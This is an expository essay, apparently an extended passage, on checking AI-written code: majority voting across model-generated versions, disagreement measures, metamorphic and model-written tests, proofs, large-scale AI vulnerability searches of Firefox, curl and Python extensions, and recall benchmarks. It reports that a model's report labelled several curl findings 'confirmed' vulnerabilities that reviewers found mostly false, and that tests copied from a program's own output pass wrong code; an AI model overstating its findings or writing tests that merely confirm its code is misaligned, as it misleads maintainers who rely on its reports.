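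The programs were good individually, and 27 of them never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Switching language or agent did not reliably make programs fail on different inputs. In 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Of those pairs, 87 had programs from different agents and 81 had programs in different languages.

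Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took the majority answer in each. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They consider this strong evidence that majority voting is worth using with coding agents.

That average overstates what voting did for a typical program. One program failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for about 218 of the 387. Voting is good at removing such an outlier because the other programs share few of its failures. Voting helped the other failing programs much less. At the 95th percentile, the count that 95% of cases do not exceed, failures fell only from 429 for single programs to 419 for groups.

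The reason is a fault that many of the programs shared. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs and two others failing together on another ten. A group of three would then get the 419 inputs wrong whenever it included at least two of the 18, as 5,406 groups (31%) do. A randomly chosen program has a 37.5% chance of being one of the 18, so on this reconstruction, voting in threes lowered the risk from the main fault by only a sixth.

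A vote among all 48 programs would have done better, because the 30 without the fault would have outvoted the 18 with it. But when more than half of the versions share a mistake, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

The same programs are more useful for checking if people investigate any difference in their outputs instead of accepting the majority's answer. All three members of a group have the fault in only 816 groups, under 5%. In 72% of groups, some members have it and others do not, so their outputs differ on the affected inputs and somebody can find out why. The test has to include at least one affected input. These make up 419 in a million, so it takes about 7,150 random inputs to have a 95% chance of including one. Running that many is practical when nobody has to work out the expected outputs. Knight and Leveson mention two systems from the 1980s that treated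 disagreement as an alarm. The Airbus A310's slat and flap control disconnected when its two programs differed by more than a set threshold, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red.

### A circle that many programs got wrong

Most of the shared failures came from one geometric calculation. Three of the specification's fifteen launch conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. For two of these conditions, many programs computed the circumcircle, the circle through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

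The points (0,0), (4,0) and (2,1) fit in a circle of radius 2 centred on (2,0), with the first two on its edge and the third inside. Their circumcircle, which passes through all three, is centred on (2,−1.5) and has a radius of 2.5. If the largest radius allowed is 2.2, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points don't fit. Two programs with this error would outvote a correct one. If all three had it, they would agree, and a team without a reference would have no reason to doubt the answer.

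Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but that doesn't explain this fault well. The specification's question is whether the points can be "contained within or on a circle" of the given radius, which is clear enough, and the programs got the geometry wrong. A rarer fault does come from the specification, which lets a programmer measure an angle in either direction. The two directions are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification also requires comparisons to six significant digits, so the results differ in borderline cases. A clearer specification would fix this rarer fault but would do little about the first, which comes from a misconception the models already have.

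The experiment covers one small program, and each combination of model, agent and language produced only one version. The specification has also been public since the 1980s, so the models may have seen it, or discussions of its pitfalls, in training. None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the first 200 tests failed on any of the million inputs. Using any one of them would have worked at least as well on these inputs as using any group of three, but a team without a reference would not have known which agent to choose.

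### How much of the promised gain voting delivers

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered more ground, with twelve models, 224 programming-contest problems, five languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, much as a real N-version system would screen its versions. For groups of three and five, they then measured how much of the gain that independence promises the vote had delivered:

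$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{R_{\text{vote}} - R_{\text{single}}}{R_{\text{independent}} - R_{\text{single}}}$$

Here *R* is reliability, and the three values are for the majority vote, the group's members on average, and the vote if the members' failures had been unrelated. In a hypothetical example, the members are right 80% of the time on average, and the vote would be right 90% of the time if their failures were unrelated. If the vote is actually right 84% of the time, its effectiveness is 0.4.

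| Versions in the group | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| From the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| In the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| With the same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| With different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most, which fits the evidence on pairs of reviewers, and changing the prompt made little difference. The two models whose failures were least alike, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 in groups of three and 0.69 in groups of five. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98 alone, compared with 0.97 for the strongest pair. A team with one clearly superior model therefore gains nothing by letting weaker models outvote it, though it may still learn from their disagreements.

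The absolute levels may be inaccurate. Nogueira and colleagues put the average reliability of a single program at 0.88, but by their own counts only about 68% of the programs they kept passed every test. The differences between kinds of group are probably safer to rely on.

Part of the shortfall may come from differences in how hard the tests are, rather than from shared mistakes. The calculation for independent failures treats all tests of a problem as equally hard, but some are harder for every program, so two programs can fail them together for unrelated reasons. On ordinary inputs, 66% of the pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, compared with 72% on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. The vote is wrong whatever the cause, but the cause matters to anyone hoping to fix the problem by choosing more varied models.

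To look for shared mistakes, the researchers read about 650 faulty programs. In one problem, about how values connect on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same underlying error: they relied on totals such as the grid's size and ignored the layout. Two programs can therefore fail on different inputs and still contain the same mistake. In another problem, many programs ran out of time on large inputs because they worked through a long series of steps instead of using a direct formula. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with that fault, and the strongest models wrote none. The problems came from contests held in 2021 or earlier, and the study left out the largest models, so the figures may differ for current models.

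Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at the reliability such software needs, which is where people would most like to rely on that assumption. Suppose two versions each fail on one input in 100,000. If their failures are independent, both will fail on one input in ten billion. To be 95% confident that joint failures are at least that rare, a team would need to run about 30 billion tests without one. A team that could run and judge that many tests could measure the pair's reliability directly and would not need the assumption.

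### Disagreement as a measure of error

Even when versions aren't independent, disagreement between them carries information. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn it into a number they call incoherence. A model writes two programs, *A* and *B*, for the same task, and both run on a random input. Incoherence, *I*, is the probability that their outputs differ. If they do, at least one of them is wrong, so

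$$I \le P(A \text{ is wrong}) + P(B \text{ is wrong}) = 2E$$

where *E* is the model's error rate, the probability that a program it writes for this task gives a wrong output on a random input. If the programs differ 12% of the time, the error rate is at least 6%. The team learns this without knowing a single correct output.

The inequality gives a minimum for the error rate but no maximum, because programs can agree and all be wrong. On MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, the average incoherence of 16 models was 12%, which implies an average error rate of at least 6%, but their actual average error rate was 30%.

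Valentin and colleagues had each model write ten programs per task and ran them on 1,000 inputs. Among tasks where at least one of the ten programs was wrong on some input, the programs disagreed with each other on 69% of the tasks in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. The average error rate was lower on tasks where all ten programs agreed on every input, but it was still 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks.

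Using more programs per task exposes more of the faulty tasks. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task exposed 40% of them, ten exposed 72% and fifty exposed 81%, though fifty cost five times as much as ten. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied, gives a similar improvement for almost no extra money. Raising it from 0.2 to 1 increased the share of faulty tasks exposed from 54% to about 80%.

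Valentin and colleagues say that their method produces no false positives, but this guarantee applies to the task, not to each program. If nine of ten programs are right and one is wrong, the method flags the task, although a team that picks one of the ten will probably get a correct program. The guarantee also assumes that each input has exactly one right output, which excludes cases like the average of an empty list. Nogueira and colleagues removed six problems from their study because those problems allowed several valid outputs.

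Programs from one model are likely to repeat that model's misconceptions, so one improvement is to compare programs from several models. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, using LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. They found that disagreement between programs from different models tracked correctness more closely than disagreement between programs from the same model.

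### Relations that must hold

Some checks, such as property tests, need neither a second program nor a known answer. A property test for a sorting program could check that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. For a list of numbers, these two properties completely determine the correct output, but few tasks are as easy to specify.

A metamorphic relation connects the outputs of several runs of one program. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes *eˣ*. Few people know the value of *e* to the power 0.3, but multiplying it by *e* to the power −0.3 must give 1. A tester can therefore run the program on 0.3 and −0.3 and check that the outputs multiply to 1, allowing for rounding. Relations can also be non-numerical. For example, a search for "whales or dolphins" should return at least as many pages as a search for "whales".

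The circle problem shows how a relation can catch a mistake that every version shares. If a circle contains the three corners of a triangle, it contains the whole triangle. So if three points fit in a circle of a given radius, they must still fit after a tester moves one of them inside the triangle. For example, the circumcircle of (0,0), (4,0) and (2,2) has a radius of 2, so with a radius limit of 2.2, a program with the fault correctly reports that the points fit. If the tester then moves the third point down to (2,1), which is inside the original triangle, the same program computes a radius of 2.5 and reports that the points no longer fit. The tester can see that the two answers contradict each other without knowing either radius.

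Other relations are just as true and would miss the fault.

| Relation | Program that uses the circumcircle |
|---|---|
| Listing the points in another order does not change the answer | Passes |
| Doubling all coordinates and the limit does not change the answer | Passes |
| Moving a point inside the triangle cannot turn "fits" into "doesn't fit" | Fails |

A correct program always satisfies a true relation, but a wrong program may satisfy it too, so in Barr and colleagues' terms the relation is complete but not sound. For example, a program that always answers "fits" passes all three tests in the table. Relations are therefore most useful when there are several and each constrains the answer in a different way.

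Barr and colleagues describe finding the relations automatically as the biggest challenge in this kind of testing. A checker model can generate them, but they may reflect the same misconception as the code. For example, a model that wrongly treats the circumcircle as the answer could generate a relation requiring the reported circle to always pass through all three points. A correct program would fail that test, and somebody might then break the program while trying to fix it. However, people usually find a relation easier to judge than an expected output, because it is a general statement they can try on a simple drawing or a small example.

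### Tests that a model writes

An ordinary test pairs an input with an expected output. A checker model can write hundreds of these in a few minutes. Even if the code passes them all, the strength of that evidence depends on where the expected outputs came from.

If the model runs the code and uses the output as the tests' expected results, the tests will pass even if the code is wrong. For the Open Library loop, it would find that the finished query contains only "year" and write a test that expects that. The test would first fail when someone fixed the loop.

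Tests of this sort are useful as regression tests, which show whether a later change has disturbed existing behaviour. As Barr and colleagues point out, they rest on the assumption that the earlier version was right. They are not evidence for that assumption. Daikon, a tool that predates language models, has the same limitation. It lists statements that held in every observed run of a program, for example that a total was never negative. Some of these are accidents of the inputs, and others describe bugs. People can filter the list, but in a study that Barr and colleagues cite, they misjudged half of the incorrect statements.

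A better approach is to have the model write the tests from the requirements, without seeing the code. The tests then no longer copy the code's behaviour, but they can still be wrong if the model misinterprets the requirements. For example, a model that confuses the two circles will write a test in which the points (0,0), (4,0) and (2,1) should not fit within a radius of 2.2. That test will pass the faulty programs and reject the correct ones.

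A person can approve the expected results, but people are not very good at this. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found that programmers are poor at judging whether a model's assertions (statements that must be true of a function's result) are correct, and that they are overconfident in their judgments. In the study's opening example, a programmer asks a model to turn a short description of a function into an assertion. The result looks satisfactory at first glance but contains two errors, and a programmer who misses them will develop a function that doesn't do what they wanted.

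A model can also choose the test inputs while the expected outputs come from elsewhere. For their 224 problems, Nogueira and colleagues used one agent to write scripts that generated ordinary, extreme and deliberately awkward inputs, and a second to check that the inputs obeyed the problem's rules. They got the expected outputs from programs written by people. A team with no trusted program can still use the model's inputs to compare several versions of the code or to test relations. However, Valentin and colleagues suspected that a model's code could look better on inputs from the same model, so they started from the benchmarks' own inputs.

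*Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) notes that small test suites systematically overestimate how well models perform. All 48 programs in the experiment by Ron and colleagues had passed 200 tests with trusted answers, and 21 later failed. A program that is wrong on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. This is why deliberately chosen edge cases are so useful, and a model that reads the requirements can be good at suggesting them.

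Coverage and mutation testing, two common measures of a test suite, don't show whether its expected outputs are right. Coverage is the share of the code that the tests execute. Mutation testing makes small deliberate changes to a program and counts how many the tests detect. Nogueira and colleagues used both to strengthen their tests, which executed 96.7% of the lines in the human-written solutions and detected 86.1% of the changes. These high scores are meaningful because the expected outputs came from trusted programs. Tests that record the behaviour of faulty code could score just as well, because they would fail whenever that behaviour changed, even if the change fixed the fault.

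### Proof against a specification

A proof leaves people to judge the specification instead of the code, which can be a real simplification. For the circle problem, with points *A*, *B* and *C* and a limit *r*, the specification fits on one line:

$$\text{fits}(A,B,C,r) \iff \text{there is a point } c \text{ with } |A-c| \le r,\ |B-c| \le r,\ |C-c| \le r$$

The specification requires that some centre *c* lie within a distance *r* of all three points, but doesn't say how a program should check this. With the example points and *r* = 2.2, the centre (2,0) meets the requirement. The circumcircle program answers "doesn't fit" for this input, so nobody can prove that it meets the specification, even if many other programs give the same answer.

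Suppose instead that a model writes both the program and the specification, and defines "fits" as having a circumcircle with a radius of at most *r*. The proof might then succeed even though the program is wrong. The best protection is a specification that describes the result people want without mentioning the method, because one that repeats the code's steps will probably repeat its mistake.

One line is also much easier to check than a program, but this line covers only part of the task. The students' programs were between 327 and 1,004 lines long, and the ordinary-language specification for the whole system was about 20 pages. Turning the whole specification into exact statements is a large job that can introduce errors of its own.

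Barr and colleagues list further difficulties. Many projects have no formal specification. Existing specifications are incomplete, so they may allow behaviour that is impossible in practice or omit behaviour that matters. Their abstract terms can also be hard to match to a program's actual output. In the anti-missile system, for example, the formula above treats distances as exact numbers, while the programs round. The students who compared cosines, and the models that measured an angle in the other direction, used methods that are valid in exact arithmetic, so both would have passed a proof that ignored rounding.

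Automatic tools often check only part of what users care about. *CONCUR* (2026) tests how well models write concurrent programs, in which several threads of work run at the same time. It checks the programs with JPF, a tool that explores the different orders in which the threads can take their steps and looks for errors such as deadlocks, where threads wait for one another forever. JPF finds faults that ordinary tests often miss, because a deadlock may occur in only one order out of thousands. But a program without deadlocks can still compute the wrong result. The researchers inspected by hand 115 of the 829 programs that compiled and passed JPF's check, and confirmed 106 as correct. If the sample is typical, inspecting all 829 would leave roughly 65 unconfirmed.

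When a model writes the specification, someone has to judge whether it is correct, and the evidence on assertions applies directly. Programmers in that study were bad at judging postconditions, the conditions that must hold when a function finishes, and a specification for a proof consists largely of these. Trying the specification on a few cases is probably more reliable than reading it. For example, a sketch of the points (0,0), (4,0) and (2,1) shows that a circle of radius 2 contains them, and a specification that gives a different answer needs correcting before anyone uses it in a proof.

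## Checking a whole codebase

A team may also want to check an existing codebase, such as a browser that developers have been adding to for twenty years. The checker then has to find faults in thousands of files without a diff to show it where to start.

The AI Cyber Challenge gives some idea of how much a diff helps. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the competition's final in August 2025. Systems from seven teams searched open-source projects for security flaws for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, 33 in challenges that covered a whole codebase and 30 in challenges that covered a single change. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared the systems with a fuzzer, a program that runs other software on huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watches for crashes. The systems found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer missed,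 15 of them in the single changes. The comparison between single changes and whole codebases isn't entirely fair, because the organisers had deliberately filled some of the whole codebases with flaws that a fuzzer could find.

Large codebases also exceed what a model can read at once. If a line of code takes about ten tokens, a model with room for a million tokens can hold 100,000 lines. curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, has about 176,000. Wireshark, a network analyser and the largest project in the competition, has 4.9 million.

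Finding suspected faults is also much quicker than confirming them. In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude to search Firefox for vulnerabilities, which are defects that an attacker could use. Claude reported the first one after twenty minutes. By the time Anthropic's researchers had validated it and sent it to Mozilla, which develops Firefox, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

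### Dividing and ranking the code

The usual solution to the size problem is to give each agent a small part of the code. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a system that runs many jobs in parallel, each on its own temporary virtual machine with one target file. This ensures that every file on the list has an agent examining it closely.

It could also hide faults that involve several files. But Mozilla's agents found a 15-year-old bug that depended on rare conditions in distant parts of the browser. The agents evidently used the target file as a starting point and could follow a suspicion into other files.

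Another way to divide the work is by type of fault. Daniel Diniz, a hobbyist programmer, searched for bugs in Python extensions written in C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make. *Systematically finding bugs in Python C extensions (575+ confirmed so far)* (Diniz, 2026) describes 13 agents that check the same code in parallel. For example, one looks for missing error checks and another for memory that the program never releases. Each agent can start from a conventional script's list of possible faults, of which 20–40% are false alarms.

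Few teams can search a whole codebase equally thoroughly, so they rank its parts. Mozilla picks files and functions using human judgement and automated signals. Anthropic began with Firefox's JavaScript engine because an agent can analyse it separately from the rest of the browser, and because it runs untrusted code from websites. Some systems in the AI Cyber Challenge scored suspicious places by combining results from several models and conventional tools. Ranking directs effort to where faults are likely or would do the most harm, but the lowest-ranked parts may not be searched at all, and finding no faults in the top-ranked parts provides no evidence about the rest.

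The core of Mozilla's search prompt is a statement that "there is a bug in this part of the code" and a request to find the bug and build a test case. That statement may be false for many files. Shahriar and colleagues found that alarming wording can raise false alarms about as much as it raises recall, so a prompt like this should produce many bad reports. Mozilla can use it because the model has to support each claim with a test that fails.

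### Refuting and reproducing a finding

A search needs a separate confirmation step because most of its reports can be false alarms. Suppose 100 of a project's 6,000 files each contain a serious defect. A model finds 80 of these defects but also wrongly flags 5% of the other files, which adds 295 false alarms. At 20 minutes per report, a person would need 125 hours to read all 375 and would spend nearly four-fifths of that time on false alarms.

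Suppose a second agent then tries to refute each report, and rejects 90% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. That leaves 72 true reports and about 30 false ones, so precision rises from 21% to 71%, but eight real defects are missed. The gain will be smaller if the two agents tend to make the same mistakes.

The AI Cyber Challenge included a small test of this kind of judgement. The organisers sent the systems 13 alerts like those code-analysis tools produce, eight of them valid. Two systems that relied mainly on a model's assessment classified ten and nine alerts correctly. Calling every alert valid would have been right for eight. The test had too few alerts to show how good the models were, but it gives no reason to rely on their assessments alone.

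An agent can provide stronger evidence by reproducing the fault. It writes an input that should trigger the fault, runs the program on it and checks whether the program fails. Mozilla had earlier tried using GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to find vulnerabilities by reading the code, but they raised too many false alarms for this to be practical on a large scale. Mozilla says that agents that create and run their own tests changed this.

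One of Diniz's findings, in the Python library bottleneck, shows how reproduction works. A function that computes a moving median requests memory. If the request fails, the function records an error but doesn't stop, and then tries to use the memory it never received.

Someone reading the function can see this, but might wonder whether something elsewhere prevents it. To find out, Diniz used a Python testing feature to make memory requests fail, then called the function. The program crashed. The fix was to add one missing line that makes the function return after recording the error.

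Failing to reproduce a flaw proves much less, because the attempt itself may be at fault. In the AI Cyber Challenge, one flaw in systemd, which manages services on Linux, caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that ran each input once discarded inputs that could trigger it. For about a quarter of Diniz's findings, the code appears to be wrong but he can't trigger the fault from Python. Systems in the competition that relied only on reproduction could confirm valid alerts but could not reject the five invalid ones.

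A reproduced fault may also have no practical effect. In pyerfa, an astronomy library, Diniz's agents found a function that writes all nine numbers of a matrix to the same place in memory, so each overwrites the last. They got wrong results from it, but after further investigation concluded that normal use of astropy, which relies on pyerfa, never reaches the faulty code path.

Reproduction also needs a test oracle, which in these searches is usually a crash or a memory error. Mozilla uses AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports when a program misuses memory, and treats certain reports as signs of a serious vulnerability without working out whether an attack is possible. These searches are therefore likely to find more memory errors than logic errors, regardless of how common each is in the code.

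### Merging duplicates and writing the report

Several agents often find the same bug. Four of Diniz's 13 agents separately flagged the bug in bottleneck, and a maintainer who received all four reports would have had to work out that they described the same problem. In the AI Cyber Challenge, one system produced more than 1,200 inputs that triggered a single bug, then ran out of resources and crashed.

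The systems merged duplicates mostly by comparing crashes, for example by the list of functions running at the time. This can merge separate flaws. Five flaws in shadowsocks, a tool for getting around internet censorship, were all in one long function and differed only by line number, and some systems treated them as one. A team that fixes one flaw and closes the others as duplicates would leave four in place, so it's worth running every saved input again after the fix.

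The final report should make the maintainers' work as easy as possible. The Firefox team told Anthropic that it trusted the reports because they came with minimal test cases, detailed demonstrations of the problem and proposed patches. Diniz asks each project how it wants to receive findings, and adjusts the agents' prompts when a maintainer points out a false alarm.

### How many reports are right

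Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, has published the outcomes of several sets of reports. The May figures below come from his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) and the November figures from his *A gold ceremony to remember* (2026). The Firefox breakdown comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude AI uncovers over 100 security vulnerabilities in Firefox*.

| Search (all 2026) | Code searched | Reported | Result of review |
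|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, February | nearly 6,000 C++ files | 112 issues | 22 vulnerabilities, 90 other bugs |
| Python extensions, spring | 44 extensions, about 960,000 lines | about 575 bugs | an estimated 85–90% real |
| curl, May | 178,000 lines | 5 vulnerabilities | 1 vulnerability, 1 other bug, 3 false alarms |
| curl, November | the curl repository | 45 vulnerabilities | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 other bugs, 4 false alarms |

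The precision of such a search depends heavily on what counts as a correct report. Anthropic's scanner sent the November reports to curl as vulnerabilities. Only 11% were vulnerabilities, but 91% described real bugs. The scanner was good at finding bugs but poor at distinguishing vulnerabilities from other bugs. A week-long search by an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits had a similar result. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026, it found 22 issues of varying severity, and curl's developers were treating one as a confirmed vulnerability.

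Who confirms a finding also matters. The May report on curl, produced by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team spent hours on them and agreed with one. Three were false alarms that described behaviour curl's documentation already covers. Running the code couldn't have exposed these mistakes, because the program does behave that way. The model needed to compare the behaviour with the documentation.

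Diniz also calls his findings confirmed, though he estimates that 10–15% are false alarms and had reproduced only about 155 of the 575, just over a quarter. The maintainer of one extension, guppy3, reviewed all 30 findings in its report line by line and identified about eight as false alarms, a rate roughly double Diniz's overall estimate. One small report is too little to establish the rate for 44 extensions, but this review is the closest thing to an outside audit of his estimate. Fixes had reached 14 of the projects, including widely used ones such as the image library Pillow.

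Some real bugs aren't worth a maintainer's time. *Using LLMs to find Python C-extension bugs* (Edge, 2026) quotes a developer who tried a related tool on Python itself and found that many fixes were "just distracting", because users were unlikely to encounter the bugs. Diniz agrees that not every finding deserves a fix and leaves the choice to the maintainers.

### The cost in money and attention

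The AI Cyber Challenge has the clearest figures on cost. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending in the final at $359,000, of which $82,000 went on language models and the rest on computing. DARPA gives a cost of about $152 per successful task, counting every accepted submission as a task, whether it was an input that triggers a flaw, a patch, a verdict on an alert or a bundle linking these together. Seven teams could all earn credit for the same flaw. The systems found 54 planted flaws and, by DARPA's count, 18 real ones that nobody had planted. Dividing the total by these 72 flaws gives about $5,000 each, including the cost of the patches. That is modest for a serious vulnerability, but more than thirty times DARPA's figure per task. It also excludes the teams' work in building the systems.

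For most projects, people's time is the scarcer resource. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. A search with Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases.

curl has far fewer people. During 2025 it received so many worthless AI-written reports that it stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities on 1 February 2026, as Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) recounts. From March the reports were much better, but there were also more of them. By late May curl was receiving more than one a day, about twice the rate of 2025. For each, the team has to verify the claim, judge its severity and, if it is real, write a patch, work out when the fault first appeared and publish an advisory. Stenberg was spending almost all his time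 on this.

Better checkers largely solved the problem of false alarms. The new problem is that correct reports also take time to handle, and a checker that finds more defects produces more of them. In July the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so that they could rest and do other work, which Stenberg (2026) calls possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

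### What a search misses

Reviewers can measure a search's precision by checking its reports, but they cannot measure its recall, because nobody knows how many defects the code contains. At best, a later search can show that an earlier one missed many defects.

That happened with curl. The May scan found one low-severity vulnerability, and many people took this as proof of how well tested curl was. The next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). One had been in the code since 2001. If the others were also there in May, the scan had found one in 18. The October release fixed another 22, including the first that curl had rated high severity since 2023. The May scan was a single run, while many people using different tools found the later vulnerabilities, so the comparison doesn't establish how good the model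 is, but it does show that a nearly clean report can be weak evidence that code is secure.

The two Firefox searches allow a similar estimate. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high. The later search with Mythos found another 180 with that rating. Mozilla describes the bugs as latent, so most were presumably in the code in February. If they all were, the February search found at most 14 of 194, or about 7%. The February search may not have covered every file that contained them, and Mozilla doesn't believe the later search found everything.

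Repeating a search with the same tool also finds more bugs. On one Python extension, a second pass by agents that knew nothing of the first found seven more. Diniz then told the agents what was already known and sent them to unexplored areas, and a third pass found another five. In Pillow, a maintainer noticed that related functions had similar bugs the tool had not reported. The overlap between two searches can help estimate how many defects both missed, although the estimate depends on how independent the searches are.

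If flaws are planted in a codebase, their total is known, so recall can be calculated. DARPA reports that the seven systems in its AI Cyber Challenge together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, a recall of 86%, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA had previously announced on stage that they found 54 of 70, or 77%. The larger total probably included flaws in five projects that the organisers did not score.

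The 86% counts flaws found by any of the seven systems, and each system alone found fewer. The winning system failed on every challenge from Apache POI, a library for reading Office files, even though the library contained seven of the planted flaws. Two of the winner's closest competitors stopped working partway through the final. Many of the flaws were also easy to find. Zhang and colleagues' fuzzer found 34 of the 63 without a language model, though it ran under better conditions than the competing systems. The seven systems found 22 of the 29 flaws it missed, or 76%.

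Those figures apply only to the kind of flaw the organisers planted. Most were handmade imitations of past vulnerabilities, and a system had to be able to trigger them through existing test programs. A natural defect may be harder to trigger, or may never cause a crash. The systems also found flaws in the same projects that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues count 25 of these, seven more than DARPA announced, but the number the systems missed is unknown.

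Some faults stay hidden until a team fixes others. One test program for PDFBox, a library for reading PDF files, could reach six planted faults that made it hang or run out of memory. Once a system triggered one of the hangs, the program kept timing out before it could reach two of the others. To find those two, a system would have had to repair the first fault and search again, which none of the seven systems attempted.

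## Measuring how many defects a checker finds

To measure recall, a tester needs code with known defects. The checker reviews the code without any hint of them, and the tester counts how many appear in its report. The tester can plant the defects, collect faults that human reviewers pointed out, or use bugs that developers fixed later. Each source leaves out some kinds of defect, so the same checker's score can vary widely with the source.

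### Planted errors

OpenAI used planted errors to train and test CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises code. Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, then explained each bug as if they had caught it in review (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). To keep the bugs hard to find, OpenAI asked the contractors to confirm that a critic model missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

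A second test set contained bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and that a contractor had noticed while rating its answers. The planted bugs were more severe on average. They were also harder for people to find, as one would expect given that a contractor had already caught each of the natural ones. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors could run the code and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example.

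Testers can plant as many errors as they need, but they plant the mistakes they can think of. McAleese and colleagues list the difference between planted bugs and a model's natural errors as one of the main limitations of their work. The defects that Claude planted for Song's experiment have the same weakness. Choosing bugs that a particular critic tends to miss also distorts the test, because those bugs will probably be harder for that critic and related models than for an unrelated model.

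The CriticGPT results also show why recall means little without a count of the comments. Critiques with more claims were more likely to mention the planted bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. But higher recall doesn't always come from more reports. In *GUITAR-Bench* (2026), agents look for planted defects by operating an application through its windows and buttons. Claude Code with an Opus model had the highest recall with 237 reports, while the same model with simpler tools sent 383 reports and found fewer of the defects.

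### Review comments and later fixes

Human review comments are plentiful and concern real changes, but some are matters of taste and, as in SWE-PRBench, they leave out defects the reviewer missed. Testers can remove some of the noise by keeping only comments that point out a bug and led the author to change the code.

Bugs that developers fixed after merging got past human review, so they are closer to the bugs a team wants a second checker to catch. However, it is hard to find the change that introduced each bug. The usual method, called SZZ after its inventors' initials, takes the lines that the fix altered or deleted and looks up which earlier change last touched them. For the Open Library loop, the fix would alter the line that stores the category, and the lookup would lead to the pull request that added the loop.

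If someone had only reindented that line after the bug was introduced, SZZ would wrongly identify the reindentation as the source of the bug. SZZ also has no earlier line to trace when a fix only adds code, such as a missing check for an empty list, so bugs caused by missing code are probably rarer in these collections than in real code. Bugs that neither reviewers nor users have noticed can't appear in any collection of fixed bugs.

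### CRBugBench

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* introduced CRBugBench, which has 1,800 review tasks. Of these, 1,000 come from 98 open-source projects in five programming languages, and 800 come from two private repositories at one large company. Half of the open-source tasks contain a bug that a human reviewer pointed out before the merge, and the other half contain one that people found and fixed afterwards.

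To collect bugs found after merging, the researchers started with 195,075 pull requests that looked like fixes and kept the 57,725 that had a substantial description of the problem. They sampled from these, had a model discard anything that wasn't a bug, and used the SZZ algorithm to trace 8,846 fixes to an earlier pull request. For each project, they kept at most the 12 fixes whose altered lines came most clearly from one pull request. Claude Opus 4.8 then rejected cases where the earlier change hadn't caused the bug, and another model check removed vague bug reports. This left 689 bugs, of which 500 became tasks.

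The researchers examined 40 bugs from both sources and judged 37 valid, meaning the bug was real and a reviewer could have detected it. Because the sample is small, up to a fifth of the tasks could be faulty, so even a perfect checker might not score 100%. The researchers also preferred bugs that trace clearly to one pull request, which may make the tasks easier than average.

Each checker received the pull request's title, description and diff, and a copy of the repository in which it could search and run code. The checker had to rank its findings by severity without knowing that there was a bug. The main measure is recall within the top five comments, which counts a bug as found only if it is among the first five findings, to reflect what a developer who stopped reading there would see.

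| Checker | Bugs caught before merge, top five | Bugs caught after merge, top five | Both kinds, first finding only | Findings per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 42.3% | 6.3 | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 38.8% | 2.8 | $1.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 36.2% | 2.3 | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 36.6% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
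| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 36.8% | 3.1 | $0.62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 29.9% | 3.1 | $0.13 |

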